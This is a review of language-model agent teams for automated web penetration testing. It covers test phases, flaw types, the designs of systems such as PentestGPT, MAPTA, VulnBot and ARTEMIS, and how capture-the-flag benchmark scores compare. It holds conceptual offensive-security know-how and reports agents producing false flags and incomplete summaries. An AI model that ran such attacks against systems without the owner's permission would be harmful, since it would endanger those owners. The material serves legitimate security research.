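# Automated penetration testing of web applications with teams of language-model agents

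## Web penetration testing and language-model agents

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its vulnerabilities and report them to the owner. A web application is a program that people use through a browser, such as an online shop. To test one, the tester mostly sends it requests that its developers did not expect and studies the responses. Specialists have long done this by hand with the help of software tools. Since 2023, researchers and companies have built systems in which language models do some or all of the work. Many of these systems divide a test among several models. One sets the tasks, others run the tools, and another may check the findings.

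Research on penetration testing with language models is recent. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) found 2 papers from 2023, 37 from 2025 and another 29 from 2026 by June of that year. Much of the motive is cost. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a comprehensive test typically costs between $2,500 and $50,000, and that about 71% of projects have to fit into a single week. The results describe the application as it stood that week, and the developers may change it the week after.

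### The course of a test

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before any testing begins, the tester and the owner agree on the goals, the scope (which systems the tester may attack) and the rules of engagement (which limit what the tester may do), and they record management's approval. Some organisations keep a test secret from their own IT staff to see how the staff react, but upper management still knows about the test and has permitted it, as Radack explains in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008).

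Discovery begins with reconnaissance, in which the tester works out which pages and functions the application has, what software it runs on and what kinds of user account exist. The *Testing* guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group that publishes free guides to web security, recommends starting passively, by exploring the application to understand its logic. The tester then probes the application, comparing the results of reconnaissance with databases of known vulnerabilities and with past experience, and looking for places where the application reacts oddly. This produces a list of suspected vulnerabilities that the tester has not yet confirmed.

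In the attack phase, the tester tries to exploit each suspected vulnerability, and a successful exploit proves that the vulnerability is real. Often the exploit gives less than full control but reveals something new about the target, such as a password or an internal system, which the tester uses in another round of discovery. NIST draws this as a loop between the two phases. Because of the loop, a planner, whether a person or a language model, can't write a complete plan at the start and has to revise the plan as results come in.

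Reporting begins with logs kept during the other phases and ends with a document that gives the owner a description, risk rating and recommended fix for each vulnerability. Other schemes divide the same work into more phases. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard has seven, listed in OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide* (WSTG), including a separate one for threat modelling before the search for vulnerabilities.

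Tests also differ in how much the tester knows beforehand. In black-box testing, the tester must infer everything from the application's outward behaviour. In white-box testing, the tester has the source code and design documents. In grey-box testing, the tester has partial knowledge or access, typically a legitimate user account. Results from one setting are a poor guide to another, since a tester with the source code can look up what a black-box tester has to guess. Peng and colleagues compared 13 published language-model systems using only black-box testing.

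### What a scanner leaves out

Companies have long automated part of penetration testing with vulnerability scanners. A scanner sends an application a set of prepared requests, compares the responses with the signatures of known vulnerabilities and lists the matches. Scans are quick, and an organisation can run them as often as it likes.

The main difference between a scanner and a penetration tester is that a scanner flags vulnerabilities that may exist, whereas a tester exploits them to confirm that they do. NIST warns that scanners often have high false-positive rates and miss many real vulnerabilities, so a person with the right expertise has to interpret the results. Scanners also handle combinations of weaknesses poorly. Several minor weaknesses can add up to a serious one, so a scanner that rates each of them as low risk gives the owner false confidence. Most penetration testers look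 for these combinations.

A penetration test takes a lot of skilled labour and can damage the target, a risk that experienced testers can reduce but not remove. For these reasons, NIST advises that a test once a year may be enough, with regular scans in between. Developers of language-model systems hope to offer a tester's judgement at close to a scanner's price and frequency.

### The flaws that testers look for

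Five kinds of flaw recur in the experiments on these systems. An injection flaw exists when an application passes a user's input to another program, such as a database, which runs part of it as a command. Cross-site scripting, which OWASP files under injection, is a flaw in which an application puts one person's input into a web page and another visitor's browser runs it as code. Broken access control lets users see or do things outside their permissions. A business-logic flaw lets someone use an application's legitimate process to harm the organisation that runs it; one example in OWASP's *Business logic vulnerability* is a shop that hands over the product before verifying the transaction. A race condition, as MITRE's *CWE-362* defines it, is a gap in time during which one piece of running code can change something that another piece needs exclusive use of.

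It is only partly known how common these flaws are. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications and ranks broken access control first; on average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one flaw in that category. Among injection flaws, cross-site scripting is more common than database injection but does much less damage. OWASP cautions that the data largely cover what the industry can test for automatically, so it fills two of the ten places from a survey of practitioners.

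Business-logic flaws are the clearest example of what such data can miss. According to OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, no scanner can detect them, and finding them depends on the tester's skill and creativity. They involve no faulty component to match against a signature, so the tester has to know what the business is trying to do in order to see them. Unlike a signature database, a language model can read the text on an application's pages and form some idea of its purpose, but experiments are needed to show whether this helps it find the flaws.

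### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. In the early system PentestGPT, the model reasoned about what to try next, and a person ran the commands and relayed the results. In an agent, software does the person's part. It carries out the action the model chooses and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it stops or runs out of budget. Researchers often call this loop ReAct, for reasoning and acting.

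A language-model system for penetration testing consists of a backbone model and a scaffold, and authors often credit one with what the other did. The backbone model is the language model that does the reasoning, usually a general-purpose model from a large AI company. The scaffold is all the software around it, including the model's instructions, the tools it may call (a browser, a command line, a scanner), its note storage, and any division of the work among several agents. In tool use, the model writes a request in a fixed format and the scaffold runs the corresponding program. Changing either the backbone or the scaffold can affect a system's results, so a comparison that changes both at once reveals little about the effect of each.

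The context window is the amount of text that a model can process at one time. The model does not retain earlier steps, so at each turn the scaffold must resend the instructions along with any previous actions and results that are still needed. In a penetration test this material grows quickly, because a single web page or scan can run to thousands of words, most of them irrelevant. If the window holds 200,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and each step adds 4,000, the window is full after 50 steps. The scaffold must then drop or summarise older material, and may lose a detail that seemed unimportant but is needed later in the attack.

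Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined the logs of 200 unsuccessful runs, 40 from each of five systems, and attributed 18% of the failures to forgotten context. In these runs, an agent found login details during reconnaissance but had lost them by the exploitation stage, so it searched for them again or failed to log in. Larger context windows help, and the researchers think the shortage of space largely disappears in models that accept a million tokens. However, they think that even better models will still lose important facts over a long test. The runs used models from 2024 and 2025, so the 18% figure is better evidence that the failure exists than of how often it happens now. Limited context space is also one reason to divide a test among several agents, since each can then keep a shorter context.

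### What a capture-the-flag score measures

Researchers often test these systems on capture-the-flag challenges. Each challenge is a deliberately vulnerable system that hides a secret string, the flag. An agent that recovers the flag has almost certainly broken in, so a program can grade each attempt by comparing two strings, and researchers can run hundreds of attempts. A common choice for web applications is the XBOW benchmark, a public set of 104 challenges from the security company XBOW. Researchers usually report the solve rate, the share of challenges solved.

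A solve rate shows whether a system can succeed. Anyone relying on the system also needs to know whether it succeeds every time and whether its reports are true. Published results often don't separate these questions, although a system can do well on one and badly on the others.

An agent may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail it on the next. Deng and colleagues set their models' temperature, which controls the randomness in word choice, to zero, but still ran each test three times and reported the best result, as earlier researchers had done. This is a fair way to measure what a system is capable of, but it can make an inconsistent system look more reliable than it is. If an agent solves a challenge in half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 87.5% chance (1 − (1/2)³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 12.5% chance of succeeding in all three.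 For a customer who pays for only one test, the chance that the agent solves the challenge is 50%.

Solving capture-the-flag challenges does not show that an agent will report accurately on real applications. Each challenge has an answer key, so the marking program rejects a wrong flag and no harm follows. Among the 13 systems that Peng and colleagues compared, 8 produced a false flag on at least one challenge, in some cases because the agent mistook similar-looking text for the flag. Changing the backbone model to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not stop this. A real application has no answer key, so if an agent mistakenly believes it has broken in, its report will contain a false finding unless somebody checks. Every challenge also has a way in, usually a single path laid by its designer, whereas a real application may have no exploitable vulnerability. Testing on challenges therefore cannot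 show whether an agent wrongly assumes that every application can be exploited.

Even counts of true findings can mislead when comparing human testers with automated tools. OWASP ignores such counts because people tend to list a repeated flaw once, while tools list every instance as a separate vulnerability. A longer report may therefore describe fewer distinct problems.

A solve rate also does not show how capable a system is outside the benchmark. In their survey, He and colleagues conclude that capture-the-flag testbeds tend to overstate real-world ability, and that a pass or fail result alone cannot distinguish real skill from a good fit to the test. For example, a model may have been trained on the solution to a public challenge. The survey lists a 2026 benchmark, CTFusion, whose developers detected 71 instances of memorisation and found that success fell by 29% after they removed them.

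### With permission and without

Owners hire penetration testers to use the same methods and tools as attackers. The work is a test because the owner has permitted it, within limits. An agent system can likewise serve a defender who has permission or an attacker who has none. A developer can restrict who uses the system and against which targets, but its loop of acting and observing the result works the same way for both.

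Attackers and defenders need different things from such a system, however. An attacker needs only one way in, can try again after a failure, and loses only time to a false lead. A defender needs each run to find the vulnerability and has to pay staff to investigate every false finding. A high best-of-three solve rate is therefore more relevant to attackers than to defenders. Attackers already had the advantage of time. OWASP's *WSTG* states that testing alone is not a good measure of security, partly because testers have limited time and attackers do not. Cheap automated tests would let defenders test more often, if they can trust the results.

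## What the design papers describe: how agents divide the work

Most published designs are based on how human testing teams divide their work. A coordinator, also called a planner, supervisor or manager, sets the tasks, and sub-agents carry them out and report back. In some designs a validator, which may be an ordinary program, checks the findings. Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. Peng and colleagues count a component as an agent only if it is a language model with its own role and context window and the authority to make decisions. Some systems contain a second model that only summarises text, and researchers have described such systems both as single agents and as teams.

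### A task tree and a human operator

*PentestGPT* (2023) began by examining how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard failed on 13 practice machines. Professional testers carried out the models' instructions exactly, even when they could see a mistake. The models failed most often because they lost track of earlier results. They also tended to pursue the most recent finding, going deeper into one service and forgetting the others.

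PentestGPT separates the overall strategy from the details. It has three modules, each a separate conversation with a language model. The reasoning module keeps a record of the whole test and chooses the next task. The generation module receives that one task in a fresh conversation, breaks it into steps and writes instructions for a human operator, who carries them out. The operator gives the results to the parsing module, which shortens long tool outputs and web pages before the reasoning module reads them. PentestGPT has no separate validator, but the operator can see whether an attack has worked.

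The reasoning module keeps its record as a task tree, which the researchers define as a pair (N, A). N is a set of nodes, each standing for a task. One node, the root, has no parent, and every other node has exactly one parent and any number of children. A gives each node a set of named attributes, such as whether the task is finished. In a test of an online shop, the root might be the shop, with the login page, search box and checkout as its children and narrower tasks below them.

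The model writes the tree as an indented list and updates it after every result. Because the model can garble the list while rewriting it, a checking step confirms that only the leaves (the tasks at the ends of branches) have changed. If anything else has changed, the model must redo the update.

PentestGPT, using GPT-4, solved six of seven easy machines and two of four medium ones, while GPT-4 alone solved four easy machines and one medium one.

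### Specialists under a manager

In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) replaced the human operator with a team of agents. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the people running the software do not know about. The researchers tested the team on 14 vulnerabilities in web software, which they ran in an isolated environment. These vulnerabilities were public, but they had become public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the researchers did not describe them to the agents.

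A planner explores the website and decides which pages deserve attention and what kind of flaw each might have. It passes instructions to a team manager, which chooses among six specialists. Four each concentrate on one kind of flaw, such as cross-site scripting or database injection, another runs a vulnerability scanner, and the last is a generalist. Each has a browser, a command line, its own instructions and, in most cases, a handful of documents about its speciality. After a run, the manager receives information about what the specialist did and can send the same specialist back with fuller instructions or try a different one. The manager thus handles the switch to another kind of flaw after a dead end, which often confused earlier agents working alone.

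In one log, the team was testing a content management system, the software behind an editable website. The manager first gave the cross-site scripting specialist only general instructions. On its first run, the specialist logged in, listed some ideas and stopped. On its second, it found a real flaw in the administration area, though not the one the researchers had in mind. On its third, it found that one too. The database specialist then failed three times, but two of its runs also explored the administration area. The manager then told a third specialist to concentrate on the menus in that area, and this specialist succeeded on its first run. Zhu and colleagues believe the manager based these narrower instructions on the failed database runs.

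No agent in the team checks the results. The researchers confirmed each success by reading the logs, and anyone using the system on a real application would have to do the same.

The team exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities in at least one of five attempts, and 18% of single attempts succeeded. Runs cost $4.39 on average, or about $24 per success, compared with the researchers' estimate of $75 for a human expert. One failure shows a limit of dividing work this way. A ticketing system's website did not mention the vulnerable part of the system, so the planner never found it and could not assign an agent to it.

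### Phases joined by summaries

*VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work by phase. It attacks whole machines, not just web applications, and always proceeds from reconnaissance to scanning to exploitation, with a different role for each phase. Within a phase, a planner writes a list of tasks, a generator turns each task into a command, and an executor runs it. The planner then judges whether the task succeeded, using a separate conversation from the one for planning, but there is no independent validator.

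The task list is a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a task and records its instruction, its result, whether it is finished and whether it succeeded. An arrow from task T₁ to task T₂ means that T₁ must be done before T₂. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the same task, so the tasks can always be done in some valid order.

A summariser passes information between phases. After reconnaissance, for example, it describes the services and software versions found, and the planner for the scanning phase works from that description. It also records any access the system has gained, so the next role doesn't have to gain it again. If the result of a single task is longer than 8,000 characters, a language model first extracts what looks important. A reconnaissance finding may therefore be condensed twice before the exploitation role can use it, and each time a model has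 to predict which details will matter later.

Other systems shorten command-line output more crudely. Peng and colleagues report that AutoPentest keeps only the first and last 3,000 characters of any output over 30,000 characters. They also cite experiments with another system, EnIGMA, in which an overly simple summariser lowered the success rate by 2.6%.

### A separate check before the report

Zhu and colleagues' team and VulnBot both leave open who should decide whether a finding is real. MAPTA, the system David and Gervais (2025) describe in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, gives that job to a separate agent. A coordinator forms hypotheses about where an application is weak and decides during the test whether to check each one itself or hand it to a sub-agent, called a sandbox agent. Each sandbox agent has its own context, so its failed attempts don't fill up the coordinator's.

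When the coordinator has enough evidence, it assembles a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration of the flaw) and states the expected effect. The validation agent runs it and returns a pass or a fail with evidence, such as data that should have been inaccessible. The test ends when a demonstration passes or the system reaches a limit on time, tool calls or money.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes ARTEMIS, a system built for long tests of large networks. Its coordinator, called the supervisor, creates sub-agents as needed instead of using a fixed set of specialists, and a separate module writes instructions for each sub-agent's task. The supervisor can read a sub-agent's logs, send it follow-up messages or stop it. In the researchers' test, up to eight sub-agents worked at once, with an average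 of just under three.

Agents often stop long before their time runs out because they judge that they have found enough. When ARTEMIS's supervisor stops early, the software treats this as the end of a session. It summarises the work so far, clears the context and restarts the supervisor. One configuration also switches the supervisor to a different backbone model when it restarts.

ARTEMIS's triage module acts as the validator. It first checks whether a submission is plausible, within the permitted scope and not a duplicate. It then tries to reproduce the vulnerability and, if it succeeds, assigns a severity and writes the report. If a submission fails the first check or can't be reproduced, the module sends the supervisor the reason, so the supervisor can correct the claim or drop it. Some false findings still got through when Lin and colleagues ran ARTEMIS alongside professional testers.

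### Four ways to hold a plan

When an agent attacking one part of an application finds a password that may open another part, what happens next depends partly on how the system stores its plan.

In a fixed sequence of phases, each role has defined inputs and outputs. But if an agent finds a password during exploitation, reconnaissance has already finished and can't use it. Peng and colleagues describe systems that reduce this problem by allowing a return to an earlier phase under stated conditions. These systems can go back only in situations their designers foresaw.

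A tree can hold several lines of attack at once, and when one fails, the planner can return to the branching point and choose another. Its weakness is that each task has only one parent. If an agent finds a password while testing a file service and then tries it on a login page, the password belongs to both branches, but the tree can store it under only one.

*PentestGPT* describes a practice machine with a file service and a website that display the same files. An attacker has to use both. GPT-4 on its own found the weakness in the file service but did not connect it to the website, while PentestGPT explored both and made the connection. PentestGPT's task tree had no link between the two branches. It probably helped by keeping both in the model's input, but the model still had to infer that they were related.

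In PentestGPT, the model writes the tree itself. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) describes a system in which the designers supply the tasks in advance and the model only chooses among them. The model then can't invent a pointless task or lose a branch while rewriting the tree, but it also can't add a task the designers didn't foresee, which is a drawback when the flaw is specific to one business.

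In a graph, a task can depend on several others. Logging in, for example, requires both the password and the login page, and the software can detect when both are ready. Changing the graph is harder. VulnBot's planner writes a new task list, and an algorithm merges it with the old one. The algorithm keeps every completed task but drops any waiting task that the planner doesn't list again, so VulnBot's record of completed work is more reliable than its record of planned work. VulnBot also keeps its graphs within fixed phases, so the planner can add the password to the exploitation plan but can't send the scanning role back to work with it. Peng and colleagues add that an invented fact can enter a graph and distort later planning.

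ARTEMIS uses a nested to-do list. The system writes the list before the supervisor starts, and the supervisor can add or remove items at any time. Lin and colleagues found a long list useful for keeping the supervisor on task. This form adapts to the password most easily of the four, since the supervisor only has to add an item. But a plain list does not record which tasks depend on which, so the supervisor has to work that out each time. MAPTA's coordinator partly makes up for this by attaching conditions to its planned probes, such as having logged in first.

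### Tools and working environments

Designers also have to decide how an agent runs its tools. The simplest way is a general shell, a command line on which the agent can run any program installed on the machine. MAPTA's sandbox agents can run only shell commands and Python code. This lets them improvise, but they have to get every detail of a command right, and models sometimes invent options that don't exist. A mistaken command can also damage the machine, so designers usually confine the shell to an isolated environment.

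Alternatively, the scaffold can give the model a description of what each tool does and what information it needs, and the model supplies that information in a fixed format. The software can then reject incorrectly formatted requests, and designers can give each role only the tools it should have. PTFusion, one of the systems that Peng and colleagues surveyed, keeps its reconnaissance and attack tools in separate services for this reason. However, every description takes up context space, and an agent can do only what the interface allows. Incalmo extends this approach by having the model output an intended action, which the software translates into commands.

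Giving agents more tools does not necessarily help. Peng and colleagues removed many of the tools from one system, CyberStrikeAI, and its score hardly changed. Agents that lacked a specialised tool generally wrote short Python programs to do the same job, although this worked less well on hard challenges.

*AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) leaves fewer decisions to the language model. The model chooses which specialists to run, but each specialist follows a procedure written in advance by people who know that kind of flaw. For example, the cross-site scripting specialist first works out where a page displays a visitor's input and what the application filters out. It then asks a language model for something to try and uses a real browser to confirm whether the attempt worked. This should make the specialist's behaviour more predictable, but somebody has to write a procedure for each kind of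 flaw. Business-logic flaws, which differ from one company to the next, are outside AWE's scope.

Agents can have separate contexts and still share a working environment. In MAPTA, each sandbox agent has its own context, but all the agents on a job share one container, an isolated software environment that the system deletes afterwards. If one agent saves a file or a login there, the next can use it without repeating the work. Sharing can also contaminate a test, because an agent may unknowingly use something that another has left behind. Separate environments avoid this, but each agent must then repeat the setup and explicitly pass on whatever the others need.

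### One suspected flaw, from coordinator to validator

In an invented example, a team organised like MAPTA is testing a small online shop built with deliberate flaws for training. The owner has supplied two customer accounts and a staff account. While browsing, the coordinator finds that every order has its own numbered page. It suspects that the shop checks whether a visitor has logged in but not whether the order belongs to that visitor, which would be broken access control.

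The coordinator gives a sub-agent a short brief containing the suspected flaw, the page concerned, the two customer accounts, the limits the owner set and the result that would confirm the flaw (the first customer can read an order that belongs to the second). The brief leaves out most of what the coordinator has read, to keep the sub-agent's context short. One of the pages left out explained that customers can share orders with their families, so the sub-agent can't tell that the shop means some orders to be visible to other people.

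After several failed attempts, the sub-agent gets the second customer's order to appear on the page. It sends the coordinator a few sentences and the steps that worked. But an earlier sub-agent had left a staff login saved in the shared container, and this one was using it without noticing. Staff are allowed to see every order. The sub-agent honestly reports that the first customer can read the order, but its summary leaves out the staff login, which would explain the result. It also found a page for issuing refunds that nothing else links to. It doesn't mention the page because the brief was about orders, so the coordinator never learns of a possibly more serious flaw.

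The coordinator turns the report into a claim that the validator can test, specifying which customer should log in, which order to open and what should appear. If the validator begins with a clean login, the shop does not show the order and the claim correctly fails. If the validator picks up the saved staff login, as it could in a shared container, the order appears and a false finding goes into the report.

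The validator can also reject a real flaw, for example because somebody has deleted the order since the sub-agent saw it. If the validator returns only the word "fail", the coordinator can't tell whether the order was missing or the sub-agent was mistaken. An explanation like those from ARTEMIS's triage module would let the coordinator try again with another order.

Family sharing is harder to handle. If the second customer had shared the order with the first, even a validator with a clean login would see the order, as the claim predicts. Rerunning an attack confirms what happens, but not whether the owner would object to it. David and Gervais acknowledge that MAPTA may report false findings for this reason, especially where business rules are complicated. To avoid the error, the claim has to include the shop's rules, and in this example only the coordinator has read them.

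### What the scores can and cannot show

MAPTA illustrates how much harder it is for a design paper to show that the division of labour produced a system's score than to show that the system exists and reached that score.

Running on GPT-5, MAPTA solved 80 of the 104 challenges in the XBOW benchmark, or 76.9%. Model fees for the whole benchmark came to $21.38. The median cost was about 7 cents for a solved challenge and 36 cents for an unsolved one. MAPTA solved 24 of 29 challenges on broken authorisation, a form of broken access control, but only 13 of 23 on cross-site scripting. It solved none of the three on blind database injection, in which the application never displays the data and the tester has to infer it from indirect signs such as delays.

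Failed attempts also used more tool calls and more time. David and Gervais suggest giving up on a challenge after about 40 tool calls, 30 cents or 300 seconds. They recognise that long runs may not cause the failures, since a difficult challenge would lead to both.

However, MAPTA's coordinator scored the 76.9% alone, with no sandbox agents and no validation agent. David and Gervais thought a single agent was enough for small applications tested without source code, and recovering the flag confirmed success. The score is therefore evidence about GPT-5 with a command line and a fairly simple scaffold. Later researchers have not always made this distinction. Jaswal and Baghel, for example, describe MAPTA's three roles and give 76.9% as its result.

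David and Gervais used the full team only on ten popular open-source applications, this time with access to the source code. The team reported 19 vulnerabilities in six of them, 14 of high or critical severity. Each application took about 51 minutes and cost $3.67 on average. Ten of the findings were under review for the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. These results are good evidence that the full team can find serious flaws in real software.

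These results do not show that the team did better than the coordinator would have alone, because there is no single-agent result on the same applications. The number of flaws the team missed is also unknown. The team found nothing in four applications, which cost about $2 each to test, compared with $8.02 for the most expensive of the others. Those four may be more secure, or the system may have stopped looking too soon.

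Comparing two published systems seldom shows whether the architecture or the model caused the difference in their results. AWE solved 54 of the XBOW challenges, far fewer than MAPTA, but it solved 87% of the cross-site scripting challenges, compared with MAPTA's 57%. Jaswal and Baghel conclude that architecture matters as much as the model's reasoning ability, but the systems also used different models, Claude Sonnet 4 for AWE and GPT-5 for MAPTA. Jaswal and Baghel regard Claude Sonnet 4 as the weaker model, so the cross-site scripting result does suggest that AWE's prepared procedure helps. AWE's lower overall score might be due to its model, its narrower range of specialists, or both.

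Some researchers try to isolate the effect of a design by removing one part and running the system again, which they call an ablation. When Zhu and colleagues removed the planner and manager and called the specialists at random, the number of vulnerabilities exploited within five attempts fell from about six to about one, out of only 14. Replacing the specialists with a single generalist cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of 2.1, and so did taking away the specialists' documents. Much of the apparent benefit of specialisation may therefore come from the documents, which a designer could also give to a single agent.

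Ablations can exaggerate the value of a part, because the designers built the rest of the system to work with it. Kong and colleagues tested VulnBot on a set of realistic tasks, each divided into subtasks. The full system completed 55 subtasks, but only 37 without the task graph, 32 without the separate roles and 27 without the summariser. The same backbone model alone completed 29. The team without a summariser thus did slightly worse than the model alone, presumably because its agents no longer received each other's findings. PentestGPT likewise did worse without its reasoning module than GPT-4 did alone. These results show that the parts of each system depend on one another, but not that a team is better than a single agent designed with equal care.

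Lin and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison when they ran ARTEMIS on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the tasks and a simpler single-agent scaffold solved 45.9%, a difference they attribute to chance. They had not expected much gain on small, self-contained targets, because ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge to the model and is meant to help with planning in large networks. Testing whether it does would require experiments that keep the model, tools, budget and targets the same and change only how the agents divide the work.

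## Controlled experiments: agent teams against single agents

Three experiments published in 2026 come closer to showing what dividing the work among agents contributes. Peng and colleagues ran 13 existing systems on the same backbone model, alongside two ordinary coding agents. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, 2026) started with a single agent and added others one at a time. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (*Baselines Before Architecture*, 2026) measured how many challenges a coding agent solves without any security scaffold and compared the result with published scores for the same models. All three experiments used the XBOW benchmark and share its limits.

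### The XBOW benchmark

XBOW had several penetration-testing firms write new challenges so that it could compare its system with professional testers, according to *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024). XBOW gave the firms a list of the kinds of flaw to cover and left the design to them. It released the 104 challenges in November 2024, and Waisman (2024) describes them in *XBOW validation benchmarks*.

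Each challenge is a small web application that runs in its own container. Narisetty and Kore (2026), in *Mako*, count 45 easy, 51 medium and 8 hard challenges, covering 26 kinds of flaw. Cross-site scripting appears in 23 challenges and default passwords in 18. Another 15 have an access-control flaw that lets a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier. Only seven involve business logic, and one involves a race condition. A system's overall score therefore depends far more on cross-site scripting than on race conditions.

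An agent attacking one of these applications can stop as soon as it finds the flag, and it has little to explore beyond the route the designer planted. This probably puts teams at a disadvantage, because a coordinator helps more when there are many places to look and many findings to track. Peng and colleagues themselves warn that challenges of this kind can't support conclusions about planning a complete attack.

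The challenges are nevertheless hard for people. In the results that Narisetty and Kore collected, a tester with 20 years' experience solved about 85% in 40 hours, a less senior tester solved 59%, and five testers together solved 87.5%. XBOW's own system solved 85% in 2024.

In August 2024 de Moor could guarantee that no model had seen the solutions during training, because the challenges were new, but that guarantee does not cover models trained after the public release. Waisman asked model developers to leave the challenges out of their training data. XBOW included a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that makes the files easy to find and exclude, and has not published official solutions. Researchers usually also plant a new random flag for each run, so a model can't recite one from memory. Dhakal and colleagues point out, however, that a model may still recognise a challenge and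 remember where its flaw is.

None of the three experiments measured how much this kind of leakage raises the scores. It probably distorts comparisons between models more than comparisons between scaffolds, since two scaffolds with the same backbone model share whatever that model has memorized. It could still hide some of the benefit of a good scaffold, because a model that has memorized how to exploit a target needs less planning.

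We can no longer infer much about a system from a perfect score. Narisetty and Kore report that their system, Mako, solved all 104 challenges with two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But about 50 of its tools were added or improved during the same campaign, many in response to failures on these challenges. Mako needed a median of two steps for the hard challenges and 7.5 for the easy ones, which Narisetty and Kore attribute to tools built for the hard ones. Their result shows how far a scaffold can be fitted to a public benchmark, but it is weak evidence of how Mako would do on an unfamiliar application.

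### Thirteen systems on one model

Peng and colleagues chose 22 of the 104 challenges (nine easy, nine medium and four hard). They ran each system twice on every challenge, always with DeepSeek v3.2 as the backbone model. A flag earned two points on an easy challenge, three on a medium one and five on a hard one, so a system that found every flag in both runs would score 130. Over 15 researchers spent four months reading more than 1,500 logs, including those from follow-up experiments.

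For comparison, the researchers tested two general-purpose coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code. Each received a command line and a short prompt, and both also ran on DeepSeek v3.2. The table shows their scores and those of the six best specialised systems.

| System | Design | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Team | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
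| LuaN1aoAgent | Team | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | Single agent | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Team | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
| Kimi CLI | Plain coding agent | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| Claude Code | Plain coding agent | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | Single agent | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |

The other seven systems scored between 18 and 54. VulnBot scored 27, and a version of PentestGPT that runs without a human operator scored 18. Both plain coding agents therefore did better than nine of the 13 specialised systems. Three single-agent systems were among the top six with or without the hard challenges, although CyberStrikeAI took sixth place by one point.

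The label "single agent" describes how these systems ran in the experiment. CyberStrikeAI has a second agent for summarising long contexts, and XBow-Competition can call a sub-agent, but neither system used its extra agent with DeepSeek v3.2. When the researchers switched XBow-Competition to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the sub-agent on a few of the harder challenges. On one of them, a cross-site scripting challenge, the main agent handed over the problem after a long series of failed attempts, and the sub-agent, starting with a clean context, solved it. Whether a system works as a team can thus depend on its backbone model as well as its code.

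Teams achieved the two highest scores, but they work very differently. In CTFSOLVER, one agent explores the application and suggests possible flaws. The system then starts several identical agents at once, each with a different suggestion, and stops the others when one finds the flag. The agents hardly communicate. Peng and colleagues consider this closer to running several single agents in parallel than to close collaboration. CTFSOLVER's score is therefore good evidence for searching in several directions, but not for an elaborate division of roles. A fairer test of the team would give one of the plain coding agents the same number of separate attempts.

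LuaN1aoAgent's agents collaborate more closely by sharing a graph of tasks and a second graph that records findings and how one led to another. The system scored highest on the hard challenges, though its 15 points came from only three successes in eight attempts.

The researchers found that agents in the weaker teams often hindered each other or failed to pass on what they knew. H-Pentest's three planning agents sometimes gave its executor conflicting advice at the same stage. CHYing's planner usually offered two plans so that the team could explore more than one path, but the main agent often followed only the higher-ranked one. In sub-agent-autopt, the executor returned too little information after a failure, and the planner then set nearly the same task again. Its successful attempts at hard challenges took an average of 801 tool calls.

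Two specialised systems can be compared more directly with the plain coding agents they are built on. XBow-Competition, which adds security instructions and a library of techniques to Kimi CLI, scored 77 against Kimi CLI's 72. Tinyctfer, which adds note-taking and a required way of running code to Claude Code, scored 68 against Claude Code's 69. One extra success on a hard challenge is worth five points, so neither difference means much. Tinyctfer's additions hindered it in one challenge, according to the logs. The plain agent sent requests directly and saw the application's full replies, while Tinyctfer had to write a program for each test and recorded only that an attempt had been "blocked", without the detail in the reply that explained why.

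Among these systems, the scaffold could lower the score much more than it could raise it. Kimi CLI scored 72 points; the best specialised system scored 16 points higher and the worst 54 points lower. Comparing a well-built team with a poorly built one can therefore show a large effect of architecture even if neither improves much on an ordinary coding agent.

The teams did not necessarily use more tokens than single agents. Single agents called the model less often, but each call included the whole history, so later calls used more tokens. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two early calls use 21,000 tokens in total and two later ones use 81,000. CTFSOLVER and LuaN1aoAgent made more calls with shorter contexts, and their token use on medium challenges was close to that of the better single agents. Speed varied by system. A successful run on an easy challenge took an average of 141 seconds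 for CTFSOLVER, 321 seconds for Kimi CLI and 54 minutes for LuaN1aoAgent.

### Tools and stored knowledge

Peng and colleagues tested whether giving a system more tools or more security knowledge raises its score, and found little evidence that either does. Both should help if teams owe their results partly to better equipment.

CyberStrikeAI scored 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. But the larger set changed its behaviour. Specialised security tools made up about 41% of its calls on hard challenges, compared with 20% on easy ones, and it solved one hard challenge in one of its two runs. It still overlooked useful tools. On a cross-site scripting challenge, it never called the tool made for that flaw and spent most of its steps on general-purpose tools.

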